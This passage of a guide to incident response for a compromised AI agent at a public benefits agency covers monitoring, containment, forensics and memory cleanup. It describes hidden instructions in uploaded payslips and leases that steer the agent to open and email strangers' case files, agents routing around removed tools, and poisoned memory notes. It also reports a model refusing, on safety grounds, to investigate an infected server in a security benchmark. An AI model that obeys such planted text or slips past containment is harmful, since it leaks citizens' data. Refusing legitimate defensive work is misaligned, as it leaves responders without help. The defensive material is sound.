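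**Changes in the mix of tools called** can reveal problems that staff wrote no rule to detect. The agency first measures a baseline. If the agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and 2% of them send a letter, about 20 letters a day is typical, with a standard deviation of roughly 4.4 if the calls are independent. A day with 40 letters is far outside the usual range, but a single malicious letter goes unnoticed because it only raises the count to about 21. New benefit rules or a new model version can also change the mix without an attack, and staff then need to measure the baseline again.

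**Unusual outbound traffic** may mean that data is leaving. The benefits agent needs to contact perhaps half a dozen addresses, so the network can block and report everything else. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and the team contained the incident within an hour, Goli reports. This is one case from a laboratory that was watching closely, so detection may usually be slower. Monitoring for unusual traffic also misses data that leaves by an approved route, such as the agency's own letters.

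**Planted marker data** consists of records that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. The benefits agency could add invented claimants to its case files and raise an alert if the agent opens one or if an invented name appears in a letter. False alarms should be rare once staff have excluded backups and similar routine jobs. Markers are good at catching bulk theft but nearly useless against someone looking for a particular person. With 400 invented claimants among 400,000 files, an attacker who opens one file at random has a 0.1% chance of opening an invented one, while an attacker who opens 1,000 at random has a 63% chance. The agency also has to keep the invented claimants out of its payments and statistics.

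An agency can use the same records to track its agents over time. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes measures that teams can compute from records of agents' actions, such as an "unsafe action rate" and the time it takes to contain an attack.

### Review by a second model and by people

A second model can check session records for problems that rules can't express by comparing the agent's actions with the caseworker's request. For example, it might flag a letter about a housing claim that mentions an unrelated person's salary, even if the agent broke no access rule.

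The reviewer has the same weakness as the agent, because a payslip that misleads one model may mislead another. Giving the reviewer only the request and the list of tool calls reduces this risk, but it also removes evidence. A determined attacker may still get through. Nasr and colleagues usually got past MELON, which also checks an agent's tool calls.

An AI reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of a million sessions produces 10,000 false alerts, as many as the classifier, so it is more useful for sorting the few sessions that a rule has already flagged. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guide treats AI outputs as derived data and calls for people to review any action with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. Agencies should also link each AI judgement to the original log entry so that someone can challenge it.

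User reports can catch harm that every automated method has missed. An applicant knows at once that the income in her letter isn't hers, and a caseworker may notice that the agent keeps bringing up one document. But reports often arrive after the harm is done, and people can't report attacks they can't see, such as one that leaves the agent's final reply looking normal. To get useful reports, the agency can put a "Something is wrong" button beside each draft and have it save the session number automatically. Helpline staff also need a way to find the session behind a letter from the letter's date and reference.

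### Shared labels for attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Each technique has a number, so agencies can compare attacks without first agreeing on names. For example, one agency may call hidden instructions in uploaded documents "the payslip trick" while another calls them "CV poisoning".

Prompt Risk DB, a third-party website that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists techniques that logging can help detect. They include direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000), indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), misuse of an agent's tools (AML.T0053), and destruction of data through those tools (AML.T0101). An analyst at the benefits agency would label the doctored payslip AML.T0051.001 and the search it caused AML.T0053. If a housing office elsewhere reports the same sequence in the same week, the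 two organizations can check whether the hidden text matches.

The labels also help an agency find gaps in its monitoring. Barmettler writes that CISA's guide tells agencies to measure their coverage against catalogues such as ATT&CK, MITRE's counterpart to ATLAS for ordinary networks. For the agent, staff can list the ATLAS techniques that apply to its tools and data, then note which detector should catch each one and when somebody last tested that it does. A technique with no detector is a gap that the agency should close or knowingly accept.

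An ATLAS label identifies the attack method but not its result, so ten reports labelled AML.T0051.001 could be ten blocked uploads or ten stolen files. Analysts should add whether the agent read the injected text, what it attempted and whether the attempt succeeded. They should also record the ATLAS version, because MITRE revises the catalogue. In a report to CISA, they should put the ATLAS number in the written description.

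## How to contain a compromised agent

When an alert shows that the benefits agent has tried to open the file of someone unrelated to its current case, the duty engineer doesn't yet know whether the cause is a doctored payslip, a stolen key or a faulty update, and finding out may take days. Containment has to work before the cause is known, and it should leave as much of the service running as is safe.

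### Nine actions, from one session to the whole system

The times below are estimates for the benefits agency and apply only if engineers have already built and tested each control. Without that preparation, even a simple action can take hours.

| Action | What it stops | What keeps running | Time to take effect | Cost to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | The agent's current run | Other sessions, which may read the same document | Seconds | One caseworker starts again |
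| Require human approval | Chosen actions, until a person accepts them | Reading, searching and drafting | Minutes | Staff time for every action |
| Remove one tool | Everything the agent does through that tool | All other tools | Minutes | One function, such as sending email |
| Make access read-only | Changes and deletions | Searches, including malicious ones | Minutes | Staff enter changes themselves |
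| Revoke credentials | All use of the account or key | Anything under other accounts | Seconds to an hour | Every job that shares the account |
| Block outbound traffic | Data leaving over the network | Internal searches and changes; paper letters | Minutes | All links to outside services |
| Freeze queues and memory | Waiting jobs and new notes | Jobs already under way | Minutes | Late letters and updates |
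| Switch model version | Faults specific to one version | All tools and access | Hours, with tests | Less predictable answers |
| Shut the system down | All new actions by the agent | Stolen keys; actions already sent | Minutes | The whole agent |

The engineer can start with any action on the list. The best choice is the narrowest one that is certain to contain the danger. If no narrow action is certain to do that, it's better to take a broader one and restore functions later.

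Ending the session is rarely enough. The payslip is still in the case file, so the attack can start again when the next caseworker opens the claim or when the software retries the failed job.

Requiring human approval for risky actions lets the agency keep using the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need approval. The approver needs to see the real recipient and attachment, taken from the tool call, because a prompt injection can also distort the agent's summary. If the agency sends 400 letters a day and each check takes two minutes, approval uses more than 13 hours of staff time daily.

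Removing a tool can fail because agents look for other ways to finish a task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes how an agent may retry a failed operation, switch to another tool or build a different workflow. If responders remove only the email tool, the agent might put a file it would have emailed into a letter instead. The paper's proposed framework, ARGUS, attaches security requirements to the effect instead of the tool. For example, every file upload needs a content scan and valid authorisation, whichever route the agent takes. Responders can do something similar by hand if they list all the routes to the same effect and close them together.

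Read-only access protects records from changes but not from theft. *SafeHarness* (2026) presents a design that sorts tools into five risk levels: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. When the software detects an attack, it disables destructive tools first and network tools next. That order makes sense if the attacker wants to delete records. If the attacker wants to copy them, the benefits agency should disable network tools first.

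Revoking credentials is the strongest of the quick actions because it affects every tool that relies on them. It may not take effect immediately, since many systems exchange a key for a temporary pass that stays valid until it expires. *SafeHarness* gives each tool its own pass, which expires after a short time or a set number of uses.

Revocation is more precise if each agent has its own identity. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted a fake key for attacking agents to find. The software revoked three agents' access as soon as they used the key, 39 to 59 seconds after serving it to them, and refused all 58 of their later requests. The other agents kept their access.

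NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending outbound traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted addresses where possible. The engineer can then block all of it with one change. The gateway doesn't cover paper letters, so someone also has to hold outgoing post.

Queues matter because other programs may run the agent's waiting jobs under their own accounts after the agent loses access. Freezing memory prevents the agent from saving a hidden instruction for later sessions and keeps the existing notes intact until the team can clean them. The team should also pause synchronisation between systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that another agent or a backup can bring the compromise back.

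Returning to an earlier model version helps if the trouble began with an update. It is risky against prompt injection, because the older version may be easier to mislead. An attacker who has copied a key can keep using it even after a complete shutdown, so the engineer should revoke the agent's credentials as well as stop its software.

A permanent limit on how fast an agent can call tools reduces the harm it does before anyone responds. But as *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the limit can't prevent a single high-impact action. For example, an agent limited to ten files a minute can still disclose the address of someone whose violent former partner is looking for them.

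### Why new instructions are weak containment

Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt their text nearly always get past added system instructions, such as a line that forbids the agent to send case files outside. A new filter rule blocks only the wording that staff have already seen. Staff also can't write either the instruction or the rule until they know roughly what the attack was.

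They also can't quickly confirm that such a fix works. If they add the line and the attack fails in all 20 replays of the payslip, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If they disable the search account instead, a refused request shows that the account no longer works on that system, and rewording the payslip won't change the result.

Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Containment then belongs in the ordinary software between the model and its tools. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) explains that hostile text can influence the action a model proposes but can't restore a permission that the software has removed. This holds only if the software checks every high-risk operation.

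Removing an agent's access works even when the cause is unknown, because a hidden instruction, a malfunction or a bad update can do harm only through that access. Someone using a stolen copy of the agent's key needs the same access. Removing it fails if there is another route that nobody has listed. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect highly capable agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so an incomplete inventory of access routes is a serious weakness.

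*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also proposes a standing form of containment. Once an agent has read untrusted material, the software marks the session as contaminated. The agent may still summarise, classify and extract information, but the software blocks high-risk actions or holds them for a person's approval, and the model can't lift the restriction. Almost every benefits application includes outside documents, so the benefits agent would work under this restriction nearly all the time. That would slow it down, but much of the containment would already be in place when an alarm went off.

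### Agents that pass work to other agents

Suppose the supplier has divided the benefits agent into a reader that extracts facts from uploads, a searcher that opens case files and a writer that drafts letters. The reader summarises the doctored payslip and includes a request for a stranger's claim in the summary. The searcher receives only this summary, which comes from a trusted part of the system. If the engineer stops only the reader, the summary stays in the searcher's queue and the attack continues.

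The engineer should therefore trace the work forward from the payslip. The engineer should stop the agent that opened it, hold every message that agent has sent since, and suspend any agent that has already acted on one of those messages. If the logs don't show which agent received which message, it's safest to stop all the agents and the program that coordinates them.

Temporary sub-agents and borrowed permissions can outlast the agent that created them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend an expiry time for every delegation, and a register of trusted agents so that systems can refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.

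The design of the system determines how far the damage can spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends that an agent that reads untrusted content should not inherit the authority of one that acts, and that no single run should combine unrestricted reading of files with unrestricted sending. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to limit communication between agents to the intended channels. If the reading, searching and writing agents share one account, the engineer can't revoke access for one without stopping the other two.

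### Actions that have already reached outside systems

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had exploited an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval. According to Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), the assistant couldn't reverse the removal. Switching off the assistant would not have put the customer back on the list.

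For each external action an agent can take, the runbook should list who can stop or reverse it and how long they have. A print contractor can pull a letter before the van leaves, and a bank may be able to recall a payment, but the agency can only ask the recipient of an email to delete it. Staff should work from the record of tool calls rather than ask the agent to undo its actions, because its next actions may also follow the attacker's instructions.

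A short delay before dispatch makes more actions reversible. If the agency holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, staff who respond within that time can stop all of them. However, every legitimate email also arrives ten minutes later.

### An agent that responds to its own incidents

An agent could also carry out containment itself in the seconds before anyone reads an alert. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, February 2026) presents and tests a system that does this.

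Developers write AIR's rules in plain language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, a harmful state to check for and the remedy. After every step, the software selects the rules for the tool the agent just used. The agent then inspects its surroundings and recent history to judge whether the harmful state exists.

In one example, a code-writing agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. To fix this, the agent must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a guard rule to prevent a repeat. From then on, AIR checks the agent's plans against that rule before each step and blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

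Xiao and colleagues tested agents that wrote code, handled objects in a simulated household or used a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing test sets, wrote the rules by hand and judged the results themselves. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough, so the researchers measured AIR only on the rest: 567 of 750 coding tasks, 143 of 250 household tasks and 47 of 210 browser tasks.

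| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Effective guard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that were repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

On average, AIR took 7 to 12 seconds to detect an incident, depending on the agent, and another 11 to 26 seconds to carry out the remedy. The checks made harmless household and browser tasks take at least 40% longer.

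When Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedies and left the agent to work out its own response, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household setting and from 98% to 77% in the browser setting. Responses also took about 30% longer. This is a good argument for writing containment steps in advance, even if people rather than an agent will carry them out.

The guard rules also worked well on repeated tasks. In 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. But the researchers used the same tasks in every round, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would work against attacks that differ from earlier ones.

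AIR's biggest weakness for the benefits agency is that it relies on the compromised agent to judge and repair its own behaviour. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR becomes less reliable when the agent reasons poorly, and suggest referring uncertain cases to people. They did not test AIR against attackers who tailor their text to mislead its checks.

AIR also checks for harm only after a step is complete. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, including posting sensitive files online, the agent could not undo the damage. Those 18 categories produced 445 of the 567 coding incidents. The agency could borrow AIR's written rules but have separate software check each tool call before it runs and revoke the account if necessary.

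### The first hour at the benefits agency

Suppose an applicant uploads a lease with a hidden instruction to open other claimants' files and email them to an outside address. The agent can search every case file. It also has an email tool for confirming tenancies with landlords, so the gateway lets its emails through. Starting at 14:00, it emails ten files a minute, the most its rate limit allows.

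| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent reads the lease and begins to open and email files. |
| 14:02 | The duty engineer gets an alert that the search account has opened a file outside the current case. |
| 14:05 | The engineer confirms from the log that the files have nothing to do with the application. |
| 14:06 | The engineer disables the search account. By now 60 files have gone. |
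| 14:08 | The engineer removes the email tool, holds all outgoing emails and letters, and calls the incident lead. |
| 14:12 | The software retries the failed job. The agent reads the lease again, but the database refuses every search. |
| 14:15 | The incident lead sets a provisional severity of 3. The model engineer freezes the job queue and memory and moves the lease out of the agent's reach. |
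| 14:25 | A search for the lease's digital fingerprint finds copies in two other applications. The team isolates those too. |
| 14:35 | The engineer tests every key in the inventory and finds that an old one in a test system still opens case files. The engineer revokes it. |
| 14:45 | Caseworkers take over the urgent applications. The privacy officer receives the list of 60 people. |
| 15:00 | A reduced version of the agent, with no search or email tool, checks new applications for missing documents. |

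If the engineer had ended the session but left the account active, the retry at 14:12 would have restarted the theft. Disabling the account stopped both runs before anyone had found the hidden line.

The engineer could act at 14:06 because the runbook had approved this step in advance, as CISA recommends. Now suppose that managers have to meet first. They join a call at 14:35 and agree at 14:50, and the engineer disables the account at 14:51. The number of files that leave the agency is

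rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

and the meeting lengthens only the time to decide. The last column below shows the effect of holding emails for ten minutes, if whoever cuts off access also stops the waiting emails before the ten minutes are up.

| Who starts containment | Access ends after | Files sent | Files sent with a ten-minute hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, automatically | 1 minute | 10 | 0 |
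| Duty engineer, with approval in advance | 6 minutes | 60 | 0 |
| Duty engineer, after a meeting | 51 minutes | 510 | 410 |

Waiting for the meeting exposes another 450 people. The agency's severity scale doesn't reflect the difference, because it rates an irreversible disclosure of either 60 or 510 files as 3. Without the speed limit, an agent that disclosed 1,000 files a minute could expose 6,000 files in the engineer's six minutes and 51,000 if the agency waited for the meeting.

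A meeting can help by identifying a false alarm. Stopping the agent needlessly for half a day would delay about 75 applications. If p is the chance that the alarm is real and one disclosed file counts as much as one delayed application, acting at once is better when 450p is greater than 75(1 − p), or when p is above 14%. If a disclosed file counts as much as ten delayed applications, the threshold drops to 1.6%. In the earlier example of a national service, about half the alerts on forbidden searches were real, so the duty engineer should not wait for a meeting.

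### Should software shut the agent down by itself?

Automatic action saves another 50 people in this example. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend software that restricts an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

The objection to shutting down an agent after a suspicious upload is that attackers could trigger the shutdown deliberately and deny the public a service. If one upload stops the agent for four hours, six a day can keep it off permanently. An attacker could do this without stealing anything or knowing how to mislead the model.

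The choice of trigger greatly affects how easily an attacker can force a stop. If the software reacts to suspicious wording, nearly every hostile upload can cause one. If it reacts to a forbidden search, the attacker must first steer the agent into making that search, which takes about 200 uploads on average if one in 200 succeeds. If the whole agent stops only after forbidden searches in three sessions, the attacker needs about 600 uploads. An attacker with a text already known to work would need far fewer. Without the stop, though, that attacker could steal files, which for most services does more harm than an outage.

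Innocent behaviour can also trigger a shutdown. In the *Optional Traps* test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one instead and lost its access. None of 85 harmless tasks caused a false alarm in AIR, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.5%. At the benefits agency, this could mean as many as 14 false alarms among 400 applications a day. Caseworkers could cope with 14 interrupted sessions, but the agent would hardly ever run if each alarm shut it down completely.

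An outage could still happen without automatic shutdown. The Australian guidance also describes sponge attacks, in which someone feeds an agent inputs that use up its computing power, memory or paid calls. The agency needs a fallback service whether or not it uses automatic shutdown.

Automatic containment is worth having if it is narrow. The software should block the forbidden action, end the session and, if the pattern repeats, disable the search account. The upload form and the check for missing documents can keep running, which fits the six agencies' advice to preserve partial functions when something fails. A person should decide on a full shutdown, unless the agent can do serious irreversible harm and nobody is on duty to stop it. If an outage could endanger lives, as with an agent that sorts emergency calls, the software should automatically transfer callers to human operators.

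## How to investigate, clean up and restart

By 15:00 on the day of the attack, the benefits agency has cut off the search account, frozen the job queue and memory, and started running a reduced version of the agent. The agency knows that 60 files went to an outside address, but not yet how many other sessions read the doctored lease, what the agent saved from it, or whether the same attack would work again. The team has to find this out before it deletes anything, because cleaning up destroys much of the evidence.

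### What to preserve before any reset

Restarting an AI agent can erase evidence. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, by comparing copies of its disk from before and after each action. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an engineer who restarts it on Monday could wipe the logs of an attack on Saturday. OpenClaw may also delete records of its sub-agents after an hour. Other agents will behave differently, so engineers should find out in advance what theirs deletes automatically.

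The safest course is to copy the agent's whole disk or cloud storage before restarting anything, hash the copy, and examine only duplicates of that copy. Whatever the method, the copy should include everything on this list.

| Evidence | What to copy | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | System instructions, the user's request and everything the software added, in order | Shows what the model read before it acted |
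| Retrieved text | The original files, the text extracted from them and the passages from the index | A hidden line may be visible only in the extracted text |
| Memory | Notes, summaries and saved examples, with their dates and sessions | The instruction may have outlived the document |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and parameters as the model saw them | The model reads these too, so an attacker can plant text there |
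| Configuration | Startup files, plug-ins, scheduled jobs, access rules and older versions of each | Shows what changed, and when |
| Credential use | Records from the database, mail gateway and cloud accounts | Reveals a thief who used a key without the agent |
| Model version | The exact identifier and settings | Replays on another version may give different results |

If the agency runs the model itself, it should also record hashes of the model's files and the surrounding software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that investigators who compare only model weights can miss the most likely places for a compromise, such as memory, plug-ins and startup instructions.

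Some evidence exists only if the agency arranged to keep it. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the full text it sends to the model. An agency that hasn't logged this text has to reconstruct it from files that may have changed since. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warned in an abstract for NIST's May 2026 workshop that investigations collapse if the information needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour wasn't recorded before the incident.

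### What the agency can't get from a supplier

An agency that rents its model can't copy the weights or check that two sessions used the same ones. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents' runs, notes that suppliers change models' weights and routing without notice. The agency usually can't inspect the supplier's filters either, so it may never learn why an attack worked one day and failed the next.

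The model's reasoning is only partly available. Some models write out intermediate steps before they act, but Gruber and Hilgert found that the suppliers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text. They found the summaries from one Gemini model informative. If a summary mentions "the landlord's instructions", investigators know which document to open first, but they still need to find the instruction there.

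On the first day, the agency should ask the supplier in writing to preserve its logs for the affected sessions and keys, and to list any changes to the model or filters since the earliest suspicious session. At the same NIST workshop, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged, so the supplier may have little to hand over. The agency also needs to run any replays soon, while the supplier still offers the model version that the attack worked on.

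### Tracing the attack

To find the text that carried the instruction, investigators start from the first clearly wrong action, the 14:00 search for a stranger's claim, and read backwards through what the model had received by then. They find the hidden instruction in the text extracted from the lease.

A harmful passage from the retrieval index can be harder to identify, because the software may have supplied a dozen passages at once. RAGForensics, a system presented in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), repeats the search behind a wrong answer, picks out the passages responsible, and continues until none remain among the top results. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to particular characters within a passage, using the logged run without access to the model's internals. That would help if someone had slipped one sentence into an 80-page rulebook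 that caseworkers still need. Both methods start from an error that someone has noticed, so they can miss planted text that has not yet caused one.

The evidence can also mislead investigators' AI tools. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) classifies these attacks and finds that no earlier benchmark measures whether they affect an investigation's conclusions. Investigators should open the lease in a plain text viewer and keep it away from any AI assistant that can send messages or change files.

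The team should find every session that read the lease. It has already found copies in two other applications by matching the file's digital fingerprint. A rescanned copy would have a different fingerprint, so the team should also search the extracted text for the attacker's email address and unusual phrases.

Notes that an agent saves to memory are harder to trace. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note in its own words. The note looks like any other, and searching for the attacker's wording won't find it. Investigators have to list every note that an affected session wrote, then every session that read one of those notes, and repeat this for the newly listed sessions until they find no more.

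Suppose five sessions at the benefits agency read the lease: the original run, the retry at 14:12 and three sessions the week before. Two of the earlier sessions saved a note that gave the attacker's address as a landlord's contact. Nine later sessions read that note, and one of them wrote a summary that two more sessions read. The agency then has to investigate 16 sessions, although only five of them read the lease.

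**Investigators should list the actions that followed.** For each session, they need every tool call with its arguments and result. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The team should also compare the agent's record with those of the database and mail gateway. Gruber and Hilgert point out that if a tool call appears in the runtime log but not in the session transcript, someone may have altered the transcript.

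Each finding should rest on records that another person can check. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) recommends preserving the content of records together with the identifiers that each run assigned to them. If the transcript shows that the agent took an address from "document 3", investigators need proof that document 3 in that session was, for example, a lease. Without that proof, an appeal tribunal couldn't verify even a correct guess.

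**The response team should separate the agent's actions from the user's.** The caseworker's name is on the session, but she asked only for a routine check. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four categories: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous request, those the agent started by itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine. After an attack, the team needs a fifth category for actions that planted text caused.

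Labels in the transcript can be misleading. In OpenClaw, a message marked as coming from the user may have come from the main agent when it appears in a sub-agent's transcript. Investigators also have to distinguish what the agent recorded from what appeared on the caseworker's screen, since she can't have approved a search she never saw. If a caseworker blames the agent for opening a neighbour's file, the record of what he typed should show whether he asked for it.

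### Why one replay proves little

To confirm the cause, the team can give the same lease to a test copy of the agent that has the same instructions and model version but only invented claimants and a simulated mail system. If the test copy ignores the hidden line, the team still can't conclude that the lease is harmless, because the same input can lead to different actions. If the hidden line works 12% of the time, a single replay will miss the problem 88% of the time.

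Replaying the attack many times gives an estimate of how often it succeeds. If 12 of 100 replays succeed, the best estimate is 12%, and the true rate is probably between about 6% and 20%. The team should count successes from what the test system recorded, such as a search for a second claim. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* notes that AgentDojo, the test suite that CAISI used, also checks the state of the simulated environment, because a model used as a judge is as vulnerable to attack as the agent.

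The rate helps estimate the risk when logs are missing. If the agency had no record of the three sessions from the week before, a 12% rate would mean about a one-in-three chance that the agent followed the instruction in at least one of them. The agency should then treat those sessions as compromised.

Replays can also test whether the hidden line caused the forbidden searches. The team deletes the line, leaves the rest of the lease unchanged and runs another 100 replays. If none produces a forbidden search, the line is almost certainly the cause, because if it made no difference, the chance of all 12 successes falling in the first batch would be less than one in 5,000. If the searches continue, the team has to look for another cause, perhaps in memory or a tool description.

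Investigators need to replay each of the access-control software's decisions only once, because the same request and rule always give the same result. *Faramesh* (2026) describes replaying recorded decisions without running the model or any tool. The benefits agency could use this method to learn why its software allowed the 60 searches, and then check whether a new rule would have refused them all.

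### AI agents as investigators

Sixteen sessions can produce thousands of log entries, so a small agency may want an AI agent to help. The closest published test is *SecRespond*, a July 2026 benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They broke into ten cloud servers by methods that ranged from guessed passwords to a malicious code package, and saved a copy of each server's disk. They gave an AI agent each copy, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert, so the agent had to find the rest by searching.

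The agent had to report on the intrusion, the server's vulnerabilities and its weak settings, and write a repair plan. Three language models scored the reports against 280 checkpoints, with up to three points for finding a problem and two for planning its repair. A security expert who graded a sample without seeing those scores agreed closely with them. Wang and colleagues tested 23 models, including these:

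| Model | Finding problems | Planning repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

Every model scored higher on finding problems than on planning repairs, and none found and fixed everything on any server. The plans often began with a correct step, such as deleting a malicious file, but omitted later ones, such as replacing leaked passwords or checking that the service still worked. On average, the models scored 75.4% for detecting visible traces, such as malicious files and processes, but 58.8% for detecting the hidden mechanisms that let an attacker return. A conventional scanner scored 43.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

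Opus 4.7 refused, for safety reasons, to investigate the server infected by a self-spreading package, so its average covers only nine servers. An agency that relies on one model could face the same refusal during an emergency, so it should have another model ready.

A written procedure sometimes helped a great deal. When Wang and colleagues added their security team's general routine to the instructions, GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1 became 12 points worse at finding problems on another server, possibly because it stopped searching after working through the routine's categories.

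This benchmark used ordinary servers, and nobody had planted text to mislead the investigating agent, so the scores don't measure how well a model would investigate the benefits agent. Newer models may do better. For now, it makes sense to let an AI agent without network access search copied logs and propose leads, while people confirm each finding and write the repair plan.

### Why replacing the model may not end the incident

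Switching to a newer model that resists the attack leaves in place any false information the attacker has already planted in the agent's notes. In the benefits agency's case, the attacker's address would still be listed as a landlord's contact, and the new model would treat it as an ordinary fact.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* argues that an instruction that stays dormant until something triggers it can sit in the model's weights, but also in memory, the retrieval index, startup files, plug-ins or tool descriptions. Replacing the model removes only what was in the weights. In a May 2026 attack that the paper cites, malicious code packages added a startup command to the settings of AI coding agents. The command ran before the user typed anything and stole credentials each time, and replacing the model would not have stopped it.

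The paper's response plan begins with cutting off the agent's access, as the benefits agency did at 14:06, and preserving the evidence. Responders then rebuild each store that the agent or an attacker could have changed from a trusted, separately protected source:

- They reconstruct memory and indexes from records of known origin, since a backup of the whole database may contain the planted text.
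- They reinstall plug-ins and templates from a fixed list of approved versions.
- They inspect startup commands one by one.
- They stop other agents from copying the old material back.
- They return network and messaging access gradually, after replacing credentials, checking the access rules and testing the agent.

The plan also assumes that an attacker will target the backups, so the agent's accounts must have no access to them, and at least one copy should be kept offline or administered separately.

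The paper reports no experiment of its own, and it found no public case of the full scenario it analyses, in which a dormant instruction spreads to many agents and destroys data. Its advice on rebuilding doesn't depend on that scenario, because a single poisoned note is enough to make a new model repeat the old one's mistake.

### Cleaning the index and memory

To clean the retrieval index, the team removes the planted document from the folder or database that feeds it, then rebuilds the index from the remaining originals. If nobody knows when the planted text arrived, the team can't assume last month's index is clean. It should rebuild from documents whose author and origin it can confirm, and hold back the rest until someone has read them. The searches that returned the planted passage should then return only approved documents.

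An agent's memory is harder to clean because useful and harmful notes are mixed together. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes how an agent can treat a malicious action that nobody penalised as a success and save it to memory, which makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested how well agents repair their own memory. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case they planted a harmful note, then asked the agent to clean up without identifying the note. Where the planting had worked, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of cases on average, but did so without losing any required good notes in only 56.1%.

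Results for complete combinations ranged from 21% to 93%, and both extremes used the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent software and models, so an agency can't judge its own set-up by one component alone. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once, and engineers who know which note to delete should do better than an agent given a vague request. The figures are still a good reason not to leave the clean-up to the agent.

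Engineers have two main ways to choose what to delete. *MemAudit* (2026) estimates how much each note contributed to the harmful behaviour and looks for notes that fit poorly with the others, then ranks the suspects. In its tests, removing the suspects made attacks much less successful. The alternative is to delete everything that came from an untrusted source, whatever it looks like. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. The score combines how much of the poison a procedure removes (E), how much useful memory it keeps (U) and how well the store resists the poison's return (R):

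2EU / (E + U) × R

Deleting by source scored highest, at 0.64, and completely removed four of the five types of planted entry. It works only if the software recorded where each note came from, including notes the agent rewrote in its own words. The team that ran this comparison also designed the memory format that records the source, so other researchers should repeat the test.

Under this formula, wiping the whole memory scores zero because it keeps nothing useful. The benefits agency might still choose to wipe it, since the official facts are in the case files and the agent's notes are a convenience. If caseworkers would need a few extra minutes per application for a week, that delay is worth accepting to be certain the memory is clean. An agency whose agent keeps the only record of its dealings with the public can't do this, and should start keeping a record elsewhere before an incident.

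Researchers have studied clean-up far less than prevention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 247 aim to prevent attacks, 14 repair a compromised system and 2 support recovery. The counts are uncertain because the two people who classified the safeguards agreed on the type only 69% of the time before reconciling their lists, but their disagreement can't explain such a large imbalance. The survey's open problems include cleaning poisoned memory, withdrawing components that others have already installed, reconstructing events and warning everyone downstream. An agency has no published method for confirming that it has found every trace of an attack.

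### Credentials, actions and citizens' records

The duty engineer revoked the agent's credentials during containment. The team should issue new ones only after the clean-up, or it may give them to a system that still contains the attacker's code. The team needs to replace every credential the agent could use or read, including those with no sign of misuse, and confirm that each old one no longer works.

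Next, the team decides who can reverse each action on the list. Suppose the agent sent tenancy details to the attacker's address in four of the later sessions and, when no landlord replied, marked those tenancies as unconfirmed. Caseworkers therefore refused housing support to two people. The number of people whose data leaked rises from 60 to 64, and the agency has two wrong decisions to correct.

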